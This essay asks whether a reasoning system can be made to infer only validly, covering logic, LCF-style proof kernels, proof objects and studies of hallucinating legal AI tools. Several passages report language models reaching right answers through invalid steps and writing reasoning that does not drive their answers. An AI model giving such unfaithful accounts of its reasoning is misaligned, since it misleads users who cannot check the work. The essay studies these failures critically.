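# Guaranteed correct inference: whether a reasoning system can be required to reason only validly

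## What "only correct inferences" can mean

Automated reasoning is the use of computers to draw conclusions from premises. A program might work out whether an applicant qualifies for a benefit, or whether a chip design does what its makers intend. For decades such programs applied fixed rules of logic. Much machine reasoning now comes from language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text and have no built-in rule that blocks an incorrect step. That raises the question of whether anyone can require a reasoning system to make only correct inferences, and whether the requirement would be worth its drawbacks.

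People who cannot check a system's reasoning have the most reason to want a guarantee that its inferences are correct. In *Computational Logic*, a survey of how computers establish facts in formal logic, Paulson (2017) points out that computers control everything from pacemakers to aircraft, and recalls the 1994 Pentium processor, whose faulty division cost Intel $475 million in recalled chips. Owners could have redone each division by hand, but then the chip would have saved them little work. Similarly, the more reasoning people hand over to a system, the less of it they can review, and a guarantee would take the place of that review.

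But "correct" can mean several things, and people who disagree about the guarantee often have different meanings in mind. Separating these meanings requires a few terms from logic.

### Valid steps and true premises

An inference is a step from premises to a conclusion. It is valid if the conclusion is true in every case in which the premises are true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives this example: Elizabeth owns either a Honda or a Saturn; she does not own a Honda; therefore she owns a Saturn. She may own both cars, only the Honda, only the Saturn, or neither. Both premises are true only if she owns just the Saturn, and in that case the conclusion is also true. The inference is therefore valid, whichever cars Elizabeth actually owns.

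An inference is valid if its conclusion would have to be true whenever its premises were, so a valid inference can have false premises. For example, "All toasters are gold objects, and all gold objects are time machines, therefore all toasters are time machines" is valid. An invalid inference can also have a true conclusion, as in "All popes live at the Vatican, and John Paul II lives at the Vatican, therefore John Paul II is a pope." All three statements were true during his papacy, but a Swiss Guard could also live at the Vatican without being a pope. The same form of argument (all As are F, X is F, so X is an A) also yields the conclusion that the Earth is a basketball, because both are round. Someone who checked only conclusions would accept the argument about the pope and notice the fault only when the same form led to a false conclusion.

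Validity also depends on what counts as a "case". The standard modern account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence* traces to the logician Alfred Tarski, fixes the meanings of logical words, such as "all", "and" and "not", and lets the other words mean anything. An inference is valid if no reinterpretation makes the premises true and the conclusion false. This is stricter than ordinary usage. "Peter is Greg's mother's brother's son, therefore Peter is Greg's cousin" looks faultless, but it depends on what "cousin" means, so a checker that works by form alone will reject it until somebody adds the definition as a premise.

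The account also excludes much sensible reasoning. If every swan observed so far has been white and Smoothy is a swan, it is reasonable to expect Smoothy to be white, but Smoothy may be black. Such an inference is defeasible, meaning that new information can overturn its conclusion. A rule that admits only valid steps forces the reasoner either to give up the inference or to add "all swans are white" as a premise and take responsibility for it.

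### Sound, complete and decidable

These terms describe single inferences. Others describe whole systems of rules. A sound system derives only what follows from the premises that its users supply. Suppose a system has one rule: from "A and B", derive A. That system is sound. Add the rule "from 'A or B', derive A" and it no longer is, because the premise that Elizabeth owns a Honda or a Saturn would now yield the Honda. (Philosophers also call a single argument "sound" when it is valid and its premises are true. That is a different property: a sound system will process a false premise as readily as a true one.)

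A complete system can derive everything that follows from its premises. The one-rule system above is incomplete because it cannot derive B from "A and B". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats soundness as a basic condition on any proof system and adds that one cannot always expect completeness.

Decidability concerns questions. A class of questions is decidable if some procedure answers every one of them, yes or no, after finitely many steps. Paulson describes how this property disappears as the language grows richer:

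- With only "and", "or" and "not", every question is decidable. A program can run through the cases, as with Elizabeth's cars, although thirty separate statements already make over a billion of them. Cleverer methods do far better, and Paulson cites a solution by Heule and Kullmann to an open mathematical problem whose proof took up 200 terabytes.
- First-order logic adds "for all" and "there exists" for individual things. It has complete systems of rules, so a patient enough search will find a proof of anything that follows. If the claim does not follow, the search may never end, and no general method can tell which situation one is in.
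- For statements about whole-number arithmetic, Alan Turing showed that no procedure decides them all. Paulson notes that even simple computer systems need arithmetic in their specifications (the formal statements of what they are supposed to do), so this limit bears on practical work.

A program that has searched for an hour without result can still abstain, giving no answer rather than risking a wrong one.

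### Three demands, and a system that meets two of them by silence

A demand for "only correct inferences" can mean three things. The first is valid steps, which means that every conclusion follows from the premises. The second is true conclusions. The third is full coverage, which means that the system answers every question that has an answer.

Valid steps guarantee true conclusions only when the premises are true, as the toaster example shows, and no system of logic can guarantee the truth of premises about the outside world. Invalid steps can also reach true conclusions, as the pope example shows. Even a complete system cannot answer every question. If the premises leave open which car Elizabeth owns, the system cannot settle it, even though she owns a particular one. When the premises do settle a question, deriving the answer may still take too long to be practical.

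A program that replies "I don't know" to everything never takes an invalid step or asserts a falsehood, so it meets the demands for valid steps and for true conclusions. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues wanted to prove that training on text leads language models into error. A model that always abstains is a counterexample to the claim that every model errs, and so is one that recites an error-free training text. They answered that such models fail to match the distribution of language, which is the task of training.

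*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) defines an accurate system as one that, for every problem, either answers correctly or abstains. The silent program is accurate by that definition. The paper therefore also considers human-level reasoning, which requires the system to have some chance of solving any problem for which a person has a provably correct solution. This is a very demanding measure of coverage, and a buyer might settle for a simpler one, such as the share of a fixed list of questions that the system answers. But the guarantee needs some such measure alongside it, because a system could otherwise meet it by never answering.

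They also distinguish accuracy from trust, which means that users assume the system is accurate. A system may never err even though nobody can establish that it never does, and users may trust a system that does err. A guarantee has to connect accuracy and trust by giving users a reason, before the system answers, to believe the answer will be right. A clean record on past questions is weaker evidence.

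Measuring coverage alone creates the opposite problem. Kalai and colleagues observe that most tests of language models award a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right is worth a tenth of a point on average, and abstaining is worth zero, so a model that always guesses outranks an otherwise identical model that abstains when uncertain. If each wrong answer lost three points, guessing would raise the expected score only above 75 per cent confidence. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports experiments that added a similar incentive to training by rewarding models for answering "I don't know". Moderate rewards substantially reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. A lower error rate is useful, but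 it does not guarantee that any particular answer is correct.

### How a contradiction yields everything

The mirror image of the silent program is one that derives every statement whatever. It is complete, since everything that follows is somewhere in its output, and it is useless. A sound system can end up in this condition through its premises alone. Suppose a company's records contain one contradiction:

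1. The warehouse is empty. (premise)
2. The warehouse is not empty. (premise)
3. The warehouse is empty or Paris is in Peru. (from line 1)
4. Paris is in Peru. (from lines 2 and 3)

Line 3 follows because an "or" statement is true if at least one of its halves is true. Line 4 uses the same rule as the example about Elizabeth's Saturn. Any statement could replace the one about Paris. The argument also meets the definition of validity, because no case makes both premises true, so no case makes them true and the conclusion false.

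William of Soissons found this argument in the twelfth century, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic*, though it is now named after the twentieth-century logician C. I. Lewis. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* repeats a joke by the philosopher Mark Colyvan, who "proves" the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem about prime numbers, in a few sentences from a known contradiction in early set theory. No mathematician would accept the proof, yet its form is valid in classical logic. A system required only to take valid steps can be expected to produce similar proofs when its data conflict.

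### Two ways to produce a chain of reasoning

A theorem prover is a program that constructs proofs in a formal language. It treats each rule of logic as an operation on statements. In the family of provers that Paulson describes, every rule is a small function in the program's code. For instance, the rule for "and" takes two theorems and returns one that joins them. If the inputs have the wrong form, the function signals an error. Only a small core of the code, the kernel, can create theorems.

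*Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) has an example that shows how little the meaning of the words matters. Its premises are that all squirgles are splonky and that Gilfred is a squirgle. From the first premise, a prover derives "if Gilfred is a squirgle, then Gilfred is splonky". It then applies modus ponens, the rule that takes "if P then Q" together with P and returns Q. The code compares the "if" part with the other premise, symbol by symbol, finds that they match, and returns "Gilfred is splonky". If the other premise were "Gilfred is splonky", the comparison would fail and the rule would not return "Gilfred is a squirgle", so the prover cannot make the mistake in the argument about the pope.

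A language model generates text by computing a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. The software around it selects one token, and the process repeats. After "All humans are mortal and Socrates is human therefore", the likely continuation is "Socrates is mortal". The model produces longer arguments the same way. If the prompt contains worked examples with intermediate steps, the model is likely to write intermediate steps too, and each new step depends on everything already written, including any mistakes. Further training, for example on human ratings, changes the probabilities but does not add a check that each line must pass before the next can appear.

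Shanahan found the resulting arguments often valid, but not always. Kalai and colleagues give a statistical reason to expect some errors from a model that has only been pretrained, even if its training text contained none. Roughly, the model's error rate when generating text is at least twice its error rate when used to classify outputs as valid or erroneous. These classification errors are unavoidable when the facts follow no pattern. For example, if 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, we should expect the model to give wrong answers on at least 20 per cent of birthdays. The implications for logic are less clear. Modus ponens follows a regular pattern, unlike birthdays, so the lower bound on errors may be very low for simple inferences.

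Shanahan was writing about the models of 2022. He allowed that larger ones might come to perform as well as a theorem prover, but he doubted whether anyone could trust them. He argues that people can trust the prover because the process that produces its sentences has the same structure as the inference. To trust a language model on its own as fully, someone would have to reverse-engineer it and find such a mechanism. Alternatively, he suggests embedding the model in a larger program that follows the rules.

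There are three positions on whether to insist on a mechanism that guarantees correct inference. Some hold that the guarantee is needed because a system that reasons for people who cannot check it should let valid inferences through and stop invalid ones, especially where errors have serious consequences. Others hold that it is impossible, and Panigrahy and Sharan offer a proof in the style of Gödel's incompleteness theorem that no system can be accurate, be trusted as accurate and still solve every problem that people can provably solve. Others think it is unnecessary because reasoning that is reliable but fallible is good enough for people's actual purposes.

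## The case for a mechanism that blocks invalid inference

People who want a built-in guarantee usually start from the position of the user. Someone who asks a system whether a contract is enforceable, or whether an insurer must pay for an operation, will act on the reply and often has no way of going through the reasoning. With every premise written out, the argument runs:

1. In high-stakes uses, people act on conclusions whose reasoning they cannot check.
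2. A person in that position needs assurance that the steps behind this particular conclusion are valid.
3. A record of good past performance does not show that the next step is valid.
4. Only a process whose structure follows the rules of logic gives that assurance.
5. Therefore, a system that offers reasoning in high-stakes uses needs such a process.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to reject a premise. The premise that users need assurance about each particular conclusion is easy to overlook, but without it the argument shows only that a guarantee would be desirable.

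### Why a perfect record might not be enough

Shanahan defends the claims about past performance and logical structure. He doubts that a language model on its own has beliefs, because it has no access to a world to check its words against. But he concedes at the outset that this objection does not apply to logic, where the meaning of the words makes no difference.

His doubt is about how the model arrives at its arguments. Given "brink, brank -> brunk" and "spliffy, splaffy -> spluffy", a model will probably continue "crick, crack ->" with "cruck". On his account, a model given a few worked arguments completes the pattern of an argument in the same way, on a larger scale. This often gives the same result as following the rule, but it doesn't guarantee that true premises will lead to a true conclusion. A theorem prover does guarantee this, because its computation mirrors the inference.

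That difference is why Shanahan would still hesitate to trust a model that performed as well as a prover. Suppose a prover and a model have each solved 10,000 problems without an error. The prover's design explains why it made no errors, and the same explanation applies to problem 10,001. The model's success might depend on something that the first 10,000 problems happened to share. Shanahan discusses a similar case in image recognition, where a system that correctly labels pictures of dogs may be responding to the kennels in the background. Such a system could label every picture correctly until it was shown an empty kennel.

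### Right answers with invalid steps

Since Shanahan wrote, developers have used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, to train models to write out long reasoning before they answer. These models reach right answers much more often, but the validity of their steps has to be measured separately.

*Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025) measured this on problems about mathematical inequalities. Grok 3 mini, a reasoning model from xAI, gave the right final answer to 71.5 per cent of the problems, but only 6.0 per cent of its solutions had both a right answer and sound steps. For OpenAI's o1, the figures were 62.5 per cent and 8.0 per cent. So about one in twelve of Grok 3 mini's right answers had a sound derivation, and about one in eight of o1's. The others resemble the argument about the pope, where the conclusion is true but does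 not follow.

Newer models have overtaken all of these, so the percentages do not describe the systems in use in late 2026. The results still show that a test of final answers can miss almost all invalid steps. A reward for final answers could miss them too, since it reinforces bad derivations that happen to reach the right answer.

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) comes closer to Shanahan's own condition, because it examines whether a model's answer depends on the steps it writes. The paper tested 16 frontier models on judging the sentiment of short texts and solving school mathematics problems, removing individual steps from each model's reasoning and recording whether the answer changed. In general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, removing a step changed the answer less than 18 per cent of the time. In one example, GPT-5.4 wrote five steps to reach a verdict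 on a text. Removing any one step left the verdict unchanged, and any single step was enough to produce the same verdict. Some models trained by reinforcement learning to reason depended on their steps considerably more.

The five steps may still have been valid, and judging the tone of a short text hardly requires that many. A valid argument from true premises also supports its conclusion however it was written. But if the answer would have been the same without the steps, they are poor evidence about the process that produced it, and Shanahan's condition for trust concerns that process.

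### Errors over a hundred steps

Small error rates matter because arguments can be long. If each step is correct with probability p, and mistakes occur independently, then all n steps are correct with probability pⁿ.

| Accuracy per step | 10 steps all correct | 100 steps all correct | 1,000 steps all correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

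A model that gets each step right 99% of the time would finish a hundred-step argument without a mistake only about a third of the time. To do so 99% of the time, it could make no more than one mistake in every 10,000 steps.

That result depends heavily on the assumption that mistakes are independent. Without it, 99 per cent accuracy per step is compatible with anything from 0 to 99 per cent of hundred-step arguments being correct throughout. The share is 99 per cent if one argument in a hundred is wrong at every step and the others are flawless, and 0 if every argument contains exactly one mistake. At 99.9 per cent accuracy per step, the range narrows to between 90 and 99.9 per cent.

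Real errors seem to cluster somewhat. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) counted factual claims, rather than inferences, in answers to legal questions, but the same arithmetic applies. One of their best systems made about 18 claims per answer on European data protection law, and 1.5 per cent of its claims were unsupported or wrong. If those errors were independent, they would have affected roughly a quarter of its answers, but the actual figure was 20.1 per cent. For a weaker system answering questions on civil law, independence would predict errors in around two thirds of answers, but 45.8 per cent had them.

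Suppose a reviewer checks each step, corrects nine out of ten wrong ones and never changes a correct one. The error rate drops from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, and the chance of a flawless hundred-step argument rises from 37 to 90 per cent. But if the reviewer also makes one in every hundred correct steps wrong, the error rate is about 1.1 per cent, slightly worse than with no review.

Repeating a review helps only if the reviewer can catch on a later pass what it missed before. A model that reviews its own work may miss a mistake for the same reason it made it. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) found signs of this in ProofGrader, a program built on OpenAI's o3 that marks mathematical proofs. ProofGrader made errors on 28.9 per cent of the proofs written by o3, compared with 23.3 per cent of those written by a Gemini model. The difference is modest,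 and o3's proofs may have been harder to mark. It is more worrying that when a proof depended on a false general claim, ProofGrader often treated the claim as true but insufficiently justified, and gave the failed proof partial credit. Repeating the review with such a program would probably not help much.

Someone who wants a guarantee can accept all of these corrections. They mean that the true figure may be better or worse than the one in the table, but a user relying on one long argument does not know which.

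### Legal research tools sold as free of hallucinations

Vendors of legal AI tools have already advertised something like a guarantee. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and Casetext claimed that its CoCounsel product "does not make up facts". A hallucination is false information that a language model presents as fact. To try to prevent them, the vendors used retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a database for relevant documents and a language model writes an answer from them.

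Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested these claims in *Hallucination-Free?*. The team, mostly at Stanford, wrote or collected 202 legal queries and registered them publicly before the evaluation, so that nobody could pick the queries that made the tools look worst. The set included bar exam questions, questions on which courts in different regions disagree, simple questions of fact, and 22 questions that contained a mistaken premise. The researchers ran the queries on three commercial tools between March and May 2024 and marked every answer by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. A second marker applied the written criteria to a sample of 48 answers and agreed with the original label on 85 per cent of them.

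| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | about 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | about 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | about 17% |

Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's tool and Ask Practical Law AI all hallucinated less often than GPT-4 working without a database. But Westlaw's tool and Ask Practical Law AI responded to fewer queries than GPT-4, and their responses were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's. Ask Practical Law AI shows why a guarantee needs a measure of coverage. It hallucinated about as rarely as Lexis+ AI, but mainly because it gave so few complete answers. Nearly half of its complete answers contained a hallucination.

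Some of the mistakes were basic. Westlaw's tool produced the claim that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed the United States Supreme Court on a point of federal law, which is impossible. Lexis+ AI returned a real case by somebody else when asked about notable opinions by a judge who never existed. The advertised guarantee still held, in a sense, because the link led to a genuine document. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool that cited *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every query would also meet that standard. LexisNexis had guaranteed that the citation existed, which software can check easily, but lawyers needed to know whether the case supported the claim.

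The study's queries were deliberately hard, so its rates are not estimates for everyday use, and they are now more than two years old. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* notes that Lexis has since released Protégé, in January 2025, and Westlaw has released CoCounsel, in August 2025. Later tests have not covered these newer products. Vals AI's *VLAIR* put about 200 questions from law firms to three specialist products and ChatGPT in July 2025, and found them 78 to 81 per cent accurate. On a combined score that also covered citations and presentation, they reached 74 to 78 per cent, while lawyers working without generative AI scored 69 per cent. But vendors could decline to take part or withdraw before publication, and *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* observed that the market leaders were all missing. Some of the companies Vals AI tested are also its customers.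 Das and colleagues tested eight systems assembled by researchers, none of them commercial products, and found unsupported or false claims in between 8 and 48 per cent of answers.

In *United States v. Farris* (2026), the Sixth Circuit, an American appeals court, examined briefs that a lawyer had drafted with CoCounsel, the newer Westlaw product. The cases cited were real, but three quotations did not appear in any of the sources, and the briefs misstated what two of the cases had decided. We can't tell from one case how often this happens, but it shows that the kind of error Magesh and colleagues described was still reaching courts in 2026.

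### Who is asking for a guarantee

The Sixth Circuit cited the Stanford study as a warning and held that lawyers must verify every citation, whatever tools they use. It refused to pay the lawyer for the appeal and referred the matter for possible discipline, but it did not ask for a better mechanism. Bar associations in New York and California also tell lawyers to understand the risks of the tools they choose. These rules rely on a person to guarantee correctness and hold that person responsible if the guarantee fails.

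*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026), a position paper by researchers in Canada, makes a stronger demand on the systems themselves. It argues that neither plausibility nor a real citation makes a legal claim reliable, and that evaluations should examine whether legal authority warrants the claim. The paper calls for better tests but does not call for a logical mechanism.

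The strongest calls for a mechanism come from people who build them. Cook (2025), in *Your AI strategy needs mathematical logic*, extends the call to health care and finance. His examples are questions about health care policies, and software agents that can send money on a user's behalf and cannot take it back. He recommends automated reasoning tools, which search for a proof that an answer follows from stated rules and return "I don't know" when they find none. Cook is a vice president at Amazon Web Services, which sells such a checking system, and his article recommends it by name. His argument may still be right, but the product needs independent evidence. He limits his claim more carefully than the legal vendors did. He would distrust a proof that a furnace will not break, and he confines the method to fields where someone can write down the rules, such as eligibility for medical leave.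 The method therefore suits rules about paying for treatment much better than it suits diagnosis.

### How far the premises hold

The premise that users cannot check the reasoning is true of only some users. A person without a lawyer who asks about an eviction may have no way to check the answer, but a lawyer can take the time to open and read each case. Magesh and colleagues write that lawyers must either verify every claim by hand, which loses much of the efficiency they were promised, or rely on the tool without knowing its risks. For professionals, then, the premise should be that they cannot check the reasoning quickly enough for the tool to be worth using. Whether that is true depends on the length and difficulty of the answer. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, twice the length of those from Ask Practical Law AI.

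Users would also need more than assurance that the steps are valid. Magesh and colleagues found that reasoning errors contributed to 28 per cent of the hallucinations in Lexis+ AI, 49 per cent in Ask Practical Law AI and 61 per cent in Westlaw's tool. Many of the others came from retrieving the wrong documents or relying on law that did not apply. For example, Ask Practical Law AI explained when the "undue burden" test applies to abortion regulations, although the Supreme Court had abandoned that test in 2022. Someone could apply the test to a new regulation by valid steps and still give bad legal advice. A mechanism that blocked every invalid inference would have prevented some of the hallucinations, but probably a smaller share than the percentages for reasoning errors, because those include plain misreadings, such as attributing a defendant's statement to the court.

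The claim about past performance is stronger, as simple arithmetic shows. A hundred-step argument needs an error rate of about 1 in 10,000 per step to be flawless 99 per cent of the time. To be 95 per cent confident that a model's error rate is below that level, testers would have to check about 30,000 randomly chosen steps and find no mistakes. The result would apply only to steps of the same kind from the same version of the model. Magesh and colleagues noticed that Lexis+ AI's answers changed during the few weeks of their study.

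Ordinary trust does not require knowing how someone reasons. People rely on lawyers and doctors because of their training, reputation and results, and can complain or sue if things go wrong. Shanahan's claim concerns full trust, the kind people place in a theorem prover, which a record of results does not seem able to supply. Whether high-stakes uses need that much trust is a separate question, and those who consider the guarantee unnecessary think measured reliability can replace it.

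Knowing how a mechanism works does not remove the need for a track record. Few people who use a theorem prover have read its code, and fewer still have inspected the chip it runs on. They rely on other people's inspection and on years of use without serious trouble. But a prover's record transfers from one subject to another. The function that applies modus ponens runs the same code for made-up objects as for tax law, so each successful use is evidence about all the others. Language models do not work this way. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026), a survey of the research, reports that models do worse on abstract or unfamiliar subjects, and that rewording a question without changing its logic can change the answer. A good record on contracts may therefore be little evidence of how a model will do on tax. This is the best reason to prefer a mechanism to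 a record, though a record is still useful evidence.

The argument's premise that only a logical process will do is false as it stands. Suppose a system reports that 8,051 is the product of 83 and 97. Anyone can confirm the answer by multiplying, even if the system guessed it. Few conclusions are that easy to check, but the same approach works for a whole chain of reasoning if every step is written in a form that a machine can examine. A language model, with all its faults, can then produce the reasoning, provided that a separate program rejects any step that does not follow. Shanahan allows for something similar when he suggests embedding a model in an algorithm that is faithful to logic. The argument therefore supports a requirement on what reaches the user, but leaves developers free to generate it however they like.

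## How a proof checker rules out invalid steps

Programs that accept only valid steps have existed since the 1970s. The computer scientist Robin Milner built an influential one, Edinburgh LCF. Paulson reports that LCF's techniques are now used in almost all the main proof assistants, which are programs for writing formal proofs and checking them by machine.

Milner's immediate problem was memory. His earlier system at Stanford stored every proof in full, on a machine that could address little more than one megabyte and that dozens of researchers shared. In Edinburgh LCF, whose manual came out in 1979, he kept the theorems and discarded the steps. *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (Paulson, 2022) quotes Milner's colleague Michael Gordon, who compared this to a lecturer with a small blackboard rubbing out the start of a proof to make room for the rest. But once the steps are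 gone, a proved statement looks the same as one that somebody typed in, so Milner had to make sure that nobody could enter a theorem without proving it.

### Theorems as a protected type

Programming languages sort values into types, such as numbers and pieces of text, and a type checker rejects a program that uses text where it needs a number. Milner and his colleagues designed a language, ML, in which a programmer can also define a new type and hide how its values are made. Code elsewhere can store and copy these values, but it can get new ones only through the type's own functions. Edinburgh LCF treats theorems as a type of this kind. Its ready-made values are axioms (statements that the logic takes as given), and its functions are the rules of inference. Any value of this type must therefore have been derived from the axioms using the rules, even though the system does not store the derivation.

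A kernel with two rules is enough to show how this works. Each theorem consists of a conclusion and the assumptions it depends on. In outline, the code is:

```
assume(P):
    return theorem(assumptions: P; conclusion: P)

modus_ponens(T1, T2):
    if the conclusion of T1 is not of the form "if P then Q": error
    if the conclusion of T2 is not exactly P: error
    return theorem(assumptions: those of T1 and T2; conclusion: Q)
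```

Suppose Ana wants to know whether her employer must keep her job open while she is on medical leave. Under the company's rules, anyone with a year's service is eligible for leave, and the company must keep an eligible employee's job open. In the table, → means "if ... then", and ⊢ separates the assumptions from the conclusion.

| Line | Function called | Theorem returned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | assume(service → eligible) | service → eligible ⊢ service → eligible |
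| 2 | assume(service) | service ⊢ service |
| 3 | modus_ponens(line 1, line 2) | service → eligible, service ⊢ eligible |
| 4 | assume(eligible → job kept) | eligible → job kept ⊢ eligible → job kept |
| 5 | modus_ponens(line 4, line 3) | service → eligible, service, eligible → job kept ⊢ job kept |

Suppose someone argues backwards that since Ana is eligible, she must have a year's service. This is invalid, because she could be eligible for some other reason. They can call assume(eligible), which returns "eligible ⊢ eligible", and pass the result to modus_ponens together with line 1. The function compares "eligible" with "service" and, because they differ, signals an error instead of returning a theorem.

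They could also try to bypass the rules by writing a function that creates the theorem "⊢ service" with no assumptions. The type checker will reject that program because code outside the kernel cannot access the operation that builds theorems. The kernel does allow assume(service), but then "service" stays on the list of assumptions in everything derived from it, as in line 5.

Every theorem from this kernel is valid. A theorem from assume has its conclusion among its assumptions, so the conclusion is true whenever they are. For modus_ponens, suppose both inputs are valid and all their assumptions are true. Then "if P then Q" and P are both true, and so is Q. Every theorem comes from a finite number of calls to these two functions, so every theorem is valid, however long the argument. A language model, by contrast, becomes more likely to make a mistake as an argument gets longer.

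This argument is about the rules, but the code can still fail to match them, and real kernels have had errors. If a programmer forgot the second comparison in modus_ponens, the kernel could derive Ana's eligibility from the company's rule combined with any other theorem.

The miniature kernel is also far from complete. Neither function removes an assumption, so the kernel can't prove even "if service then service" without relying on an assumption. Real kernels have a rule that removes P from the assumptions and puts "if P then" in front of the conclusion. They also have rules for the other logical words.

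### Letting anyone propose a proof

People rarely call the rules one at a time. They usually work backwards from the goal, using programs called tactics. For the goal "job kept", a tactic might return two smaller goals, "eligible → job kept" and "eligible", along with a function that will call modus_ponens once the user has proved both. Suppose a faulty tactic returns only "eligible". The user proves it, but the tactic has no "if" statement to give to modus_ponens, so the kernel signals an error. Paulson (2012) says in his slides, *LCF + Logical Frameworks = Isabelle (25 Years Later)*, that a bad tactic wastes the user's time but does not violate soundness.

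The mathematician Tom Hales relied on this protection in Flyspeck, a project to check his own proof of the Kepler conjecture. The conjecture says that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. *Proof Auditing Formalised Mathematics* (Adams, 2016) describes how Hales divided the main text into about 700 smaller results and offered a cash bounty for each. He would consider a proof from anyone, in any style, if it established the agreed statement without adding axioms, and he reran each one himself. The finished proof of the main text took about 1.3 billion basic steps in HOL Light, a prover descended from Milner's.

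A contributor's skill determined how soon a result arrived, but the kernel rejected invalid arguments. Sabotage is harder to rule out because the proofs were programs that ran alongside the kernel, and Adams warns that such a program might replace one of the prover's trusted parts.

### Proofs that others can check

Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq), two widely used proof assistants, keep the steps that Milner threw away. The software uses the user's script to build a proof object, which spells out the whole proof in the basic rules of the logic. The kernel then checks this object. According to *50 years of proof assistants*, the two systems use essentially the same formal language.

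In that language each statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is a value of that type. A proof of "if P then Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. Let s be a proof that Ana has a year's service, f a proof of "service → eligible", and g a proof of "eligible → job kept". Then f(s) is a proof that she is eligible, and g(f(s)) is a proof that the company must keep her job. To check g(f(s)), the kernel first confirms that f takes a proof of "service" and that s is one. It then does the same for g and f(s), and finally compares the type of the result with the statement the user claimed to have proved. If e is a proof that Ana is eligible, the kernel rejects f(e) because f takes a proof of "service", just as the miniature kernel rejected the backwards argument.

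People can check a proof object without trusting the software that produced it. Paulson cites Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk, who say that a proof assistant meets the "de Bruijn criterion" if a small independent program can check its proofs. Sceptics can write that program themselves, and then they need to trust only it and the logic. Milner's design gives them no proof object to check, so they have to trust his kernel.

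Proof objects also take up a lot of memory. Paulson (2025), in *Why don't you use dependent types?*, calls them "completely unnecessary and a huge waste of space", because the type checker already ensures that only legitimate steps are executed. He is not neutral, since he created Isabelle, a leading proof assistant that follows Milner's design. The two designs overlap. Adams counts Coq among the systems that protect theorems with a kernel like Milner's, and Paulson says Isabelle does without proof objects "most of the time".

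Paulson's argument seems right for a mathematician who runs the prover on her own machine. But if the company's system produced the answer and Ana can't inspect that system, she could give a proof object to a union or a tribunal, which could run its own checker. That is probably worth the extra storage for a system that reasons on other people's behalf.

### Why checking is easier than finding

Someone searching for a proof can usually take many possible steps at each point. With 20 options at each of ten steps, there are about 10 trillion possible sequences, and perhaps only a few of them reach the goal. A checker that receives one sequence only has to examine its ten steps.

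In *Towards Trustworthy AI Results using Evidence Structures*, Bowers and Ludäscher (2025) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, whether 474,397,531 is prime. It wrote a program that tried every possible divisor up to about 21,781, and answered yes. When they asked for evidence that they could check without trusting the model, it produced a Pratt certificate. The certificate consists of the prime factorization of 474,397,530 (one less than the original number), which is 2 × 3 × 5 × 251³, and a "witness", 46,305,020.

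To check the certificate, one raises the witness to the power N − 1 and confirms that dividing the result by N leaves a remainder of 1. One then confirms that the powers (N − 1)/2, (N − 1)/3, (N − 1)/5 and (N − 1)/251 all leave remainders other than 1. If all five checks succeed, the powers of the witness leave N − 1 different remainders, none of which shares a factor greater than 1 with N. These remainders must be all the numbers from 1 to N − 1, so none of those numbers except 1 divides N, and N is prime. The checks take fewer than 300 multiplications if one keeps only the remainder each time, and they work however the model found the witness. At the end of the exchange, the model wrote the certificate and the theory behind it in Lean, so that Lean's kernel could check both.

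Checking a proof can still take a lot of computing time. According to Adams, about 23,000 of the inequalities in Flyspeck took around 5,000 hours. But the program that checks that each step is valid can stay small, no matter how long the proof is or how complicated the software that found it.

A language model can therefore do the job of a tactic or of one of Hales's contributors. It proposes steps, and the kernel decides whether to accept them. If the model is unreliable, users will get fewer answers, but the answers they do get will follow from the formal premises. (Whether those premises say what the user meant is a separate problem.)

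### Why the mechanism has to apply its rules

It might seem simpler to write down the rules of logic and give them to the language model as part of its instructions. Lewis Carroll, the author of *Alice in Wonderland* and a logician, described the difficulty with this long before computers. Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), imagines a conversation about three statements:

- A: If two things are each equal to a third, they are equal to each other.
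- B: Two sides of a certain triangle are each equal to some third thing.
- Z: Those two sides are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but does not yet accept that Z follows, and it challenges Achilles to force it to accept Z. Achilles asks it to grant C, the statement that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise agrees, and Achilles writes C in his notebook. But the Tortoise still hasn't accepted Z, so Achilles needs D, the statement that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. When the narrator returns some months later, the notebook contains a thousand and one steps. In their introduction to *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, Abeles and Moktefi (2017) note that nobody replied to the dialogue in Carroll's lifetime, though philosophers now treat it as a classic.

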